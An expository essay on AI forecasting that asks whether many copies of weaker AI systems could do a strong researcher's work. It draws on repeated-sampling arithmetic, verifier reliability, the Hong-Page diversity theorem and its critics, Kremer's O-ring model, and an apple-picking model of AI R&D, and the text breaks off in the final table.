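# Can Many Mediocre AI Systems Replace One Capable Scientist? The Gap Between Human-Level AI and AI That Does Science

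## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

Forecasters of artificial intelligence try to work out when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, and what will follow once they do. Much of that work comes back to scientific research, because an AI that can do science can also help to build the next AI. Two linked questions divide the field. One is about numbers: can a large group of AI systems, each weaker than a good researcher, together do the research that one strong researcher could do? (Call this substitution.) The other is about time: how long does it take to get from AI with the general ability of an ordinary person to AI with the ability of a scientist? (Call this the delay.)

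Whether many mediocre systems can replace a capable scientist affects the length of the gap between human-level AI and AI that does science, because AI models can be copied. Training a model is expensive, but developers can then run as many copies as their computers will hold. Adding ten thousand copies takes chips and electricity, whereas a country would need decades to produce ten thousand more physicists. If many copies can make up for limited ability, AI as good as an average person could do science soon after it arrives, because its owners would copy it. If they can't, the delay depends on how hard it is to improve a single system, which might take months or decades. But a short delay would be only weak evidence that copies can make up for limited ability, since single systems might have improved so fast that nobody needed many copies.

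### Human-level, research-grade, mediocre

Human-level general ability means performing about as well as an ordinary competent adult across most intellectual tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to making this measurable. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field's usual name for AI of broadly human ability, as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts the tests that psychologists give to people to measure ten equally weighted abilities. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's results varied widely by ability, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for long-term memory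 storage, the ability to go on learning from recent experience.

Researchers call such a profile "jagged", and it makes it hard to assign a system a single "level". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that the systems in the 2025 study fail the well-educated-adult test because it requires them to match the adult across the whole profile. It also criticizes the definition for leaving open whether a system has to act on its own or only perform when prompted. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful sense, and treats speed of adaptation to new tasks as the clearer measure.

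Research-grade ability means the ability to produce new results that experts in a field accept as contributions, without anyone spelling out the steps. Much of this definition is open to argument. Experts accept many minor papers, so an AI system would meet a standard of "publishable" much sooner than a standard of "important". And if a person chooses the question for the system, that person has arguably done the hardest step.

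AI can also reach research-grade ability before human-level ability. The "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues, described in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), separates depth (how well a system does a given task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). Human-level ability is mostly about breadth and research-grade ability mostly about depth, and a jagged system can acquire depth first. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists things frontier AI can already do at great expense, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If those results count as contributions, and no AI yet has the full profile of an educated adult, then research-grade ability came first in parts of mathematics,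 and the delay there was negative. The delay is probably better understood field by field than as a single number.

"Mediocre" means making less progress per unit of work than a good human researcher, so whether a system is mediocre depends on the unit. A model that needs a thousand pages of reasoning to get where a scientist gets in one is mediocre per page, but it may still cost less and take less time. Averages can also mislead. One system might produce something slightly useful on every attempt, while another produces nothing 999 times and a real discovery on the thousandth. The two could have the same average, but someone who can run a million copies would much prefer the second.

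### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could exceed human thought. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom* reproduces, Bostrom imagines a brain copied into software and running ten thousand times faster than the original, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. (It matters that the brain in this example could have written the thesis anyway.)

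A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many general domains, according to *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum. It does best on tasks that can be split into parts, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better.

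A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, so it can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals.

The dispute over mediocre AI has the same structure, but the systems only have to match one strong researcher, which is a far lower bar. Everyone agrees that AI developers can run more systems and, to some extent, faster ones. They disagree about whether greater numbers and speed can substitute for quality. Someone who thinks a scientist is an ordinary person who has done a great deal more thinking will expect substitution to work, while someone who thinks a scientist has thoughts the ordinary person would never have will expect it to fail. Bostrom, as quoted by organism.earth, thought the gap between a dull and a clever person was tiny on any wide scale of minds.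 A much-copied chart that places the village idiot beside Einstein is based on the same idea.

His chapter also distinguishes "direct reach" from "indirect reach". The three forms differ in direct reach, the tasks each is good at, but he argued that they share the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. By the same reasoning, a crowd of mediocre systems might never find a new theory of gravity but still do enough AI research to build a system that could. Replacing capable scientists in AI research would then be enough to replace them in every other field.

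*Superintelligence 5* is less favorable to collectives than Bostrom's scheme might suggest. It notes that a collective needs work that can be divided, spends more effort on communication between its members, and cannot finish any single item as quickly as one fast mind. A person who works ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner. *Superintelligence 5* lists one apparent advantage of groups, the variety of knowledge and approach among their members, but adds that one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn. This advantage is doubtful for AI, since copies of one model all know the same things.

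### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The simplest way to use many copies is repeated sampling: have the model attempt the same problem many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

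If p is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. When p is small, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts. A one-in-a-million chance therefore requires about three million attempts, which is far too many for people but conceivable for software. If p is zero, the chance of success is zero for any number of attempts.

Much of the argument about substitution depends on whether p is tiny or zero, which is hard to tell from results alone. After a thousand failures in a row, we can conclude only that p is probably below about 0.3%, not that more attempts are pointless.

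Problems also vary in difficulty, so an average p can include many problems for which p is close to zero. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from a standard mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding Gemma-7B, a model from another company, would probably help little, because the two models' solve rates have a correlation of 0.80 across problems, so they mostly fail on the same ones. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the exact figures will not carry over to newer models, but averages will still hide differences between problems.

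Then someone has to find the good attempt. A verifier is anything that separates good answers from bad ones, such as a proof checker, a software test, a laboratory experiment or a judge. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct attempt exists times the probability that the verifier picks it out when there is one. More attempts raise the first probability, but they do not make the verifier more accurate.

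This problem is severe for weak systems. Suppose p is again 1%, and the verifier passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones pass. An answer drawn at random from those that passed has a 17% chance of being correct, and making more attempts wouldn't change that. If the verifier passed only 0.1% of wrong answers, the chance would be 91%. The less often a system succeeds, the more accurate its verifier has to be, so mediocre systems depend on verifiers much more than good ones do.

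*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found this pattern early. As the number of attempts grew, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose past 95%, but the usual ways of choosing an answer stopped improving before a hundred attempts. Iyengar, working partly with the samples released from that study, reports that on one test 98% of problems had at least one correct attempt, while a majority vote chose the right answer on roughly 43%. Adding judges may not close such a gap, since a third of the wrong answers in another of Iyengar's tests fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

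The formula so far assumes that a single attempt can produce a whole result, which is seldom true of research. If a result takes ten steps and a system gets each one right half the time, it gets all ten right about once in 1,024 complete attempts. If a verifier can check each step separately, the system needs two tries per step on average, or twenty single-step tries in all. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) formalises this reasoning. It proves that repeated sampling makes a useful next step increasingly likely to appear among the candidates, but does not make that step recognisable. A local verifier that reliably rejects unsound steps can make it recognisable.

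Even with perfect checking, the ten steps must still be done one after another. Serial depth is the number of steps in a piece of work that must wait for earlier ones. It is one of several limits on doing research in parallel, because extra copies don't reduce it.

Substitution then depends on four conditions:

- Each attempt, at the whole problem or at a part of it, has some chance of success.
- The attempts differ from one another, so that they do not all fail in the same place.
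- A verifier can pick out the good attempts, and makes few enough mistakes for the rarity of success.
- The work divides into parts that systems can do separately and somebody can put back together.

Today, an "attempt" usually comes from an agent, which is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine and acting on the results. Several agents that share or divide a task form a multi-agent system.

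Human scientists have research taste, which is skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and in interpreting the results. It partly substitutes for a verifier, because a researcher with good taste rejects most ideas before spending time or money on them. A system can do without much taste and try every idea when an outside check takes seconds, as with a proof checker, but not when the check is a clinical trial.

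### Why forecasters care

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth could allow ten billion AI instances, more than the number of people alive, to run for every one that can run today. Even if spending on hardware stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, which would bring a billion-dollar job down to just under a thousand dollars in a decade. However, more advanced models may each need far more computing power, and developers may use much of the new supply for other things. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI systems as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, but they also describe capabilities that no current model or group of agents can reach, even with very large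 amounts of computing power. In those cases, p is zero or effectively zero.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts the effects of such growth. In its simple model, a thousandfold increase in research effort would produce more than a century's technological progress within a decade. The paper forecasts that AI research capability will grow at least ten-billion-fold in the ten years after AI reaches parity with humans. Even if a unit of AI effort accomplished only a thousandth as much as a unit of human effort, a ten-million-fold increase would remain. But that increase wouldn't help if mediocre effort contributed nothing to some necessary parts of the work.

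The sharpest version of the question concerns AI research itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses a family of models that borrow an equation from the economics of growth:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and having to coordinate, so doubling the workforce less than doubles the pace of progress (at λ = 0.5, it raises the pace by 41%). The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When AI systems do the research, labour equals computing power times efficiency, so each improvement in efficiency enlarges the workforce looking for the next one. If λ exceeds β, efficiency in this model grows faster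 than any exponential, even with a fixed stock of computers.

Ord points out that this describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since the workers multiply without any of them becoming cleverer. The models treat AI labour as able to do the job, and one that Ord discusses explicitly assumes that AI performs research and development as well as a human. The substitution question is whether that assumption can be relaxed. If many weaker systems can replace a good researcher, the loop can start before any single AI is research-grade. Otherwise it can't start until one is, and the delay determines how long that takes. Ord expects that such a loop would speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research and society's own deliberation, so the wait also gives time to prepare.

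## The case that many weaker AIs can do a strong researcher's work

The case for substitution starts with the fact that training a large language model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has just finished training one already has enough chips to run a huge number of copies. A 2023 estimate of that number leads to a forecast that AI will overtake human researchers while each piece of its thinking is still worth much less than theirs.

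### How many copies the chips can run

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, because the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about 6N operations per token of data, because working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much as processing the token. The whole training run therefore costs about 6ND operations. A cluster of chips that finishes the run in T seconds performs 6ND/T operations a second. If the developer then uses the same cluster to run the model, it can produce this many tokens a second:

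$$\frac{6ND/T}{2N}=\frac{3D}{T}$$

N cancels out because a bigger model takes more compute to run, but its developer also needed a bigger cluster to train it in the same time. Oddly, the more compute a model takes to train, the more copies its training cluster can run, since developers usually train bigger models on more data. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, the cluster can then produce about 5.2 million tokens a second, enough for about 100,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each.

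The 2023 calculation applied this to the whole world. It put the world's AI chips at about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second and assumed that a quarter of them would run human-level AI if it existed. If the model were so large that those chips would need a year to train it, they could still produce about 23 million tokens a second, or roughly 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second. They could run more copies of any smaller model.

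The estimate depends most on the assumption that models will keep needing as much data as they do now. People become scientists after reading a tiny fraction of what a model reads. If AI learned that efficiently, developers could use the same computing power to train a much larger model, but they could run fewer copies of it. Assuming that a quarter of the world's chips could run the model is also probably too generous, since many lack the memory for so large a model. But developers can run more copies on the same chips by storing the model's parameters less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate it. The stock of chips has also grown since 2023. If developers increase data and parameters in proportion, four times as many chips would mean about twice as many tokens a second.

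All these numbers describe what the hardware would allow. In 2026, Anthropic reported actually running about 30,000 agents at once on one of its internal platforms.

### How weak thinking could add up

Suppose the world had 100,000 people researching AI, who never slept. At 23 million tokens a second, AI would produce 230 tokens for each second of their thinking. It would match their combined work once a token was worth 1/230 of a second of a researcher's thinking. By the time a token was worth a full second, AI would be doing 230 times as much research as they were. So if the value of a token rises gradually, AI will overtake human researchers while each token is still worth much less than a second of their thinking. Price supports the same conclusion, since a token costs much less than a second of a researcher's time.

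Low-quality output can add up to good research in three main ways. A system can think for a long time, writing out many small steps where an expert would make one leap. A group of systems can divide a task much more finely than people would bother to, until each piece is easy enough for a weak system. Systems can also use repeated sampling, making many attempts at the same problem. Language models can also share results more easily than human teams, which need meetings to do so. Models write one token at a time but can take in a long text almost at once, so an agent could split into ten copies, have each follow a different line of thought, and then have every copy read all ten results.

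But none of this shows that the tokens add up to a strong researcher's work. The 2023 calculation explicitly assumed that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, humans will go on doing nearly all AI research until a single system becomes good enough. AI would then overtake them by a huge margin, because the chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies would already exist. The calculation shows only that if numbers or speed can substitute for intelligence, developers will be able to run enough copies.

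AI might instead take over research one task at a time, without many weak systems ever replacing a researcher. It would start with the tasks it already does as well as a person, and people would do the rest. AI's mediocrity at those other tasks might then never matter much, because nobody would use it for them.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering, arrived after the calculation and gave it some support. OpenAI's o3, announced in late 2024, scored 75.7% on a test of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as many tokens. At around the same time, one leading system for fixing real software bugs used a median of 2.6 million tokens per fix, which would take a person roughly a hundred hours to read. Newer systems score higher, but these two clearly got their results by doing a very large amount of thinking.

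It is less clear that the thinking was mediocre. Developers train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, which probably improves the individual steps as well as adding more. If so, reasoning models are partly an example of single systems getting better. The distinction also matters for safety. Supporters of the 2023 argument hoped that people could easily supervise a collective of weak thinkers, since a human reader could understand every step. Long chains of thought make supervision harder, because a supervisor often can't judge a step in the middle without reading what came before. Training on final answers could also teach models to write in ways that people can't follow.

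### Different systems instead of more copies

The argument so far concerns copies of one model. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that the gain from using many systems comes from the differences between them. They think AI can surpass human ability in every intellectual field, but that developers are taking the wrong approach by competing to build the single best model. In their view, major discoveries come from groups whose members approach a problem differently.

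Proponents say that varied groups search more widely than any one researcher could. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data gave Watson and Crick, who worked with different theoretical tools, the constraints they needed to find the double helix. Varied groups are also slower to settle on a wrong answer. In the middle of the twentieth century, an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of peptic ulcers. Most researchers dropped the idea, but a few did not, and they turned out to be right in the 1980s. A group can also have some members be careful while others pursue long shots, whereas a single researcher who avoids errors will avoid most long shots too.

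Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI teams to get these benefits more easily than human teams do. People who disagree about methods irritate each other and spend a lot of time coordinating. AI models don't have these problems, and pursuing an unpromising idea takes some computing power instead of years of somebody's career.

The historical cases are good evidence that variety helps, but weaker evidence that many less able researchers can replace a strong one. Franklin, Watson and Crick were very able scientists. For the substitution argument to hold, the important contributions would have to come from ordinary researchers, as the much-disputed Ortega hypothesis claims.

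### Can diversity beat ability?

Singer and Garzino Demo draw a mathematical version of the argument from Hong and Page (2004), whose *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* offers both a simulation and a theorem.

In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a point with a high value. Each problem solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps 1, 4 and 11 looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with four points and eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of its steps reaches a higher value. There are 1,320 possible solvers. When they work as a group, each one starts where the last one stopped, and the group stops when no solver can find a higher value.

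Hong and Page compared the ten solvers with the best individual scores to ten drawn at random. Over 50 trials, the ten best averaged 92.56 as a group, while the ten random ones averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. The random group's lead shrank to about one point when each group had twenty members. It grew to about two and a half points when the solvers could choose steps of up to 20.

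This differs from repeated sampling, where the group can do only as well as its luckiest member. Page says in *Making the Difference* that the benefit comes from combining different tools, which together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone.

Comparing the group with the best single solver is closer to the question of whether many weaker systems can replace a strong one. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3, while the random solvers averaged 85.6 on their own and ten of them together reached 94.7. But even the worst of all 1,320 solvers scored 84.3, only three points below the best, so the simulation shows only that a group can make up for a small difference in ability. A wide gap, like the one between an ordinary adult and a physicist, would need a different test.

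The theorem applies to any problem with a single best answer, on these conditions:

- No solver ever replaces an answer with a worse one, and a solver that has stopped gains nothing by trying again from the same place.
- Every solver fails to find the best answer from at least one starting point.
- From every answer except the best one, at least one solver in the pool can move on.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

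Under these conditions, Hong and Page prove that there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals from a bigger random draw. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the conditions. There are four possible answers, and each solver turns the answer it receives into another one or leaves it alone:

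| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| *Average value reached* | | 12/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Solver 1 is the best of the three, but it gets stuck at b if it starts at a or b. Together, the three always reach d. For example, from a, Solver 1 moves to b, Solver 2 moves to c, and Solver 1 then moves to d.

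Romaniega says that a group without Solver 1 cannot outperform Solver 1 here, which is true if outperforming means finding the best answer from a starting point where Solver 1 doesn't. But Solvers 2 and 3 together have a higher average value, 13/16 compared with Solver 1's 12/16. They always get to c or better, though they never get from c to d. Whether they can replace the stronger solver depends on whether we want good results on average or, as is often the case in research, the one result that only the stronger solver can reach.

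### What the critics found

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem does little more than restate its conditions. These conditions guarantee that the whole pool together always finds the best answer, that no solver can always do so alone, and that many copies of one solver do no better than a single copy.

She illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. If you instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best solvers, you will almost certainly have fifty copies of the single best one, which together can solve no more than one copy can. The first group does better because it has the other five solvers as well as the best one.

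Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published. If two answers can have equal value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the group may never reach the best answer. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but even then it doesn't explain the simulation, in which all the solvers can get stuck at the same point.

Her other main criticism was that the random groups won because they were random, not because they were diverse. When she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than typical random groups. Grim, Singer and colleagues disagree in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They repeated the simulation on 1,000 random circles of values, and random groups won on 97.6% of them. Groups chosen to cover as many different step lengths as possible beat the random groups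 by a significant margin. On this evidence, diversity does help, but Hong and Page's measure of it was poor.

Grim and colleagues then found a more serious limit. On a random landscape, doing well once is mostly luck. The step lengths 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best solvers on one landscape and in none of the nine best on the next two. Real experts do well on new problems of the same kind. To model this, the researchers smoothed the landscapes so that neighboring points had similar values. The same solvers then tended to do well on one landscape after another. Once the landscapes were smooth enough for that, groups of the best solvers beat random groups, though only slightly (0.760 to 0.756 in one setting). With a larger choice of step lengths, the random groups did better again. As a rough rule, random groups needed the longest available step to be about three times the smoothing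 factor, which is the average distance between the points with randomly set values.

It's hard to say which of these cases is most like scientific research. Skill carries over between related scientific problems, which favors groups of the best problem solvers, but science also has an enormous range of possible methods, which favors variety. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that neither of the two models they examined can show when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier work on group problem solving and reports that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, whereas ability tends to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems. Much of AI research consists of such technical problems.

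For AI, the theorem's most doubtful condition is probably that no solver ever makes an answer worse. This in effect assumes that every solver has a perfect verifier. Where checking is slow or unreliable, a group of weak solvers could easily abandon a good answer for a worse one.

### Building a team out of AI models

Supporters of substitution can argue from this theorem or from the number of copies, but they can't simply combine the two arguments. Romaniega points out that, under the theorem's conditions, a million Einsteins do only as well as one. Likewise, 500,000 copies of an AI model would do only as well as one copy. Real copies can do better, since one could continue where another stopped, or they could divide the work. But if extra copies of the best solver keep adding something, the theorem no longer guarantees that a diverse group will beat them.

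Singer and Garzino Demo are strict about what counts as "many". Many current models send each token to a few of several internal "experts", but this doesn't qualify because developers train those experts together toward one objective, so they share blind spots. Asking a single model to criticize its own work isn't enough either, because a critic with the same training will usually miss the same things.

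They suggest three sources of real variety. The simplest is to make each copy's choice of words more random, so that some copies abandon a line of reasoning on which others are stuck. Another is to give copies different roles, such as an economist and a political theorist. The deepest is to use models with different training data or internal designs. But the first two still rely on one underlying model, so the objection to self-criticism seems to apply to them too. For example, telling a model to be a chemist doesn't give it information about a chemical reaction that it lacked before.

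That leaves differently built models, which are much scarcer than copies. Singer and Garzino Demo name seven prominent ones, each from a different developer. If their failures overlap as much as those of the two small models in Iyengar's test, combining all seven may help little.

How the agents are organized also matters. On large projects, a lead agent could divide the work and combine the results, much as the head of a laboratory does. Singer and Garzino Demo worry that a cautious lead agent would reject strange ideas before other agents had developed them. For the most original work, they prefer something closer to a scientific community, in which separate groups of agents pursue their own ideas and publish results that other groups review or try to repeat. The reviewers would also be AI models, so they would have to recognize good ideas that they could not have produced themselves.

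## The case that numbers cannot replace ability

Sceptics of substitution accept that developers can run an enormous number of copies of an AI system, but doubt that the copies' combined work would match a strong researcher's. Economists have long asked the same question about human workers, and have modelled several ways that adding workers can fail to help.

### Rosen's superstars

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why the best performers in some fields earn far more than others who are almost as good. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* describes the two conditions in his explanation. The first is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. Hearing many mediocre singers, for example, doesn't replace hearing a great one. The second is that many people can enjoy the same performance at little extra cost, as with a recording. Together,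 these let the best singer serve most of the market, even if listeners can barely hear the difference between that singer and the next best.

The second condition clearly holds for research. Once somebody has proved a theorem, everyone can use it, and another proof that is nearly as good adds little.

The first condition is less certain. Several mediocre singers can't replace a great one because nobody combines their performances into a better one, but researchers combine their work all the time. Several ordinary lawyers can research a case as well as a famous one could, though only one of them can address the court at a time. Rosen's argument is therefore strongest for parts of research that have to happen in a single mind, such as noticing that two seemingly unrelated problems are the same. But he assumed that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so his argument isn't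 evidence for that claim.

AI also differs from singing in that developers can copy their best performer. Rosen's reasoning explains why they would run their best model instead of a weaker one, if they could afford to, but it doesn't settle whether many runs of that model could do the work of a better one that nobody has built yet. Big differences in success also don't prove big differences in ability. A slight advantage can win most of a market, so the very uneven output of human scientists might come from fairly small differences in talent.

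### Kremer's O-rings

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes a different problem, which is that one mistake can ruin everyone else's work. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Leaving out machinery and other capital, his formula is

$$\text{expected output}=nB\times q_1q_2\cdots q_n$$

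Here n is the number of tasks, and B is the output per worker if everyone does the job perfectly. Each q is the average share of the product's value that survives one worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker ruins the product one time in twenty, or always takes 5% off its value.

Because the formula multiplies the q's, small differences in skill grow quickly with the number of steps. If a research project has ten steps, a researcher who gets each one right 90% of the time will complete all ten 35% of the time. A researcher who gets each one right 80% of the time will do so 11% of the time. With a hundred steps, the stronger researcher would succeed about 130,000 times as often as the weaker one, though neither would succeed often.

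Multiplication also makes a good worker most valuable when the other workers are good. Suppose a better system raises the success rate of one step from 50% to 90%. If the other nine steps each succeed 99% of the time, the project's chance of success rises by 37 percentage points. If they each succeed 80% of the time, it rises by only 5 points. Kremer concludes that firms will group workers of similar skill. By the same reasoning, one excellent AI system would achieve little if its work depended on steps done by many mediocre ones.

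Kremer assumes, rather than proves, that quantity can't replace quality; for example, two mediocre chefs can't stand in for a good one. He argues that this assumption fits a range of economic facts, such as that secretaries earn more at investment banks than at ordinary ones, and that rich countries specialise in complicated products like aircraft. He accepts that each of these facts may have other causes.

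In his model, quantity can still help in one way, because a firm can repeat the whole process as often as it likes. A team that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in four complete attempts, about the same as the stronger team's chance in one. But the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines the ideas of Rosen and Kremer in one model of the economy. The weakest inputs hold down a product's value when it needs all of them, and the best producers matter most when buyers can switch between finished products. Research seems to have both features, since a project needs all its steps, but only one of several rival projects has to succeed. If so, a crowd of weak systems should be better at trying many short projects than at finishing a long one.

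### Several tries at every step

Kremer's formula assigns one worker to each task. Suppose the weaker researcher can make up to three independent tries at each step, and a reliable check shows whether a try has worked. A step then fails only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.8% of the time, so all ten steps succeed about 92% of the time. The stronger researcher, with one try per step, succeeds 35% of the time. Most steps work on the first try, so the weaker researcher needs only about 12 tries on average for all ten. The stronger researcher could use the same method and reach 99%, but the gap between them would shrink to seven percentage points.

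Kremer recognised this exception and gives the example of an aeroplane with two pilots, one of whom is a backup. In such cases it is best to pair the most skilled workers with the least skilled, which is the opposite of his main result.

The weaker researcher's improvement depends heavily on having a reliable check. Without a check, the researcher could try each step three times and take the majority answer. If each try can give only one of two answers, this raises the success rate to about 90% per step and 33% per project, slightly less than the stronger researcher achieves alone. With a check that passes half of all wrong results, the weaker researcher does no better, getting only 89% of steps right and completing 31% of projects even with unlimited tries.

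Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested redundancy on a long chain of steps, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate agent running GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Each agent saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. For every move, the system kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

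The mathematics explains why so few votes were enough. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for voting. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

A single agent that gets each move right 99% of the time has practically no chance of getting through a million moves. If agents vote on each move until one answer leads by three votes, the whole chain has a 34% chance of success, and a lead of four raises that to 99%. But if each agent is right less than half the time, more voting makes the result worse. At 40% accuracy, a lead of four votes would pick the right answer only 16% of the time.

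Voting also requires agents to make different mistakes. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. During the full puzzle, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so their experiment shows that many weak agents can carry out a known plan but doesn't show that they can think of one.

Engineers have known for decades how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) argues that organisations can't simply do the same, partly because perfect reliability would take an infinite number of parts. This matters less if near-perfect reliability is enough. In the voting system, the lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. *How to Count to One Thousand* (Sobel, 1992) reports a similar result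 for a person who has to count many objects but might lose track and need to start again. The fastest method is to group the objects into stacks, then into stacks of stacks, and the number of layers also grows with the logarithm of the task's size.

Sah's second reason is that people don't communicate perfectly, so errors and biases spread between them. Software can copy text exactly, but a copied report can still be wrong or leave out something important. In the Towers of Hanoi, each agent could describe everything the next one needed in a few numbers, but passing on everything relevant about a half-finished research project is much harder.

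The disagreement over Kremer's model is largely about which steps of research are easy to check. A computer can test in minutes whether a change makes a program faster, but a poor choice of research question may not show up until years of work have depended on it. In a version of Kremer's model where workers notice mistakes between stages, the best workers do the last stages, because an error there wastes the most earlier work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted much of the figure, while he painted the face and hands. Research may often need the opposite arrangement, with the most able person choosing the question first, because nobody notices a mistake there until much later.

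### The apple-picking model

Some weaker workers may be unable to do a step at all, however often they try. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Cunningham and Shetty of METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems do long tasks, models this limit. It treats possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while AI agents find apples faster than people for the same money but can reach only the lower branches.

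Let λ be the share of apples within an agent's reach. Let x_H and x_A be the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples. The share of apples still on the tree is then

$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

The first term covers the lower branches, where both humans and agents pick. The second covers the upper branches and doesn't contain x_A, so spending more on agents can't reduce it.

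As an invented example, suppose that half the apples are within reach of agents. A million dollars spent on people finds 63% of the apples on the tree (r_H = 1), and agents find the low ones ten times as fast for the money (r_A = 10). The model then gives these shares of apples picked:

| Budget | Agents only | Humans only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| $200,000 | 43% | 18% | 43% |
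| $700,000 | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| $1 million | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| $3 million | 50% | 95% | 97% |

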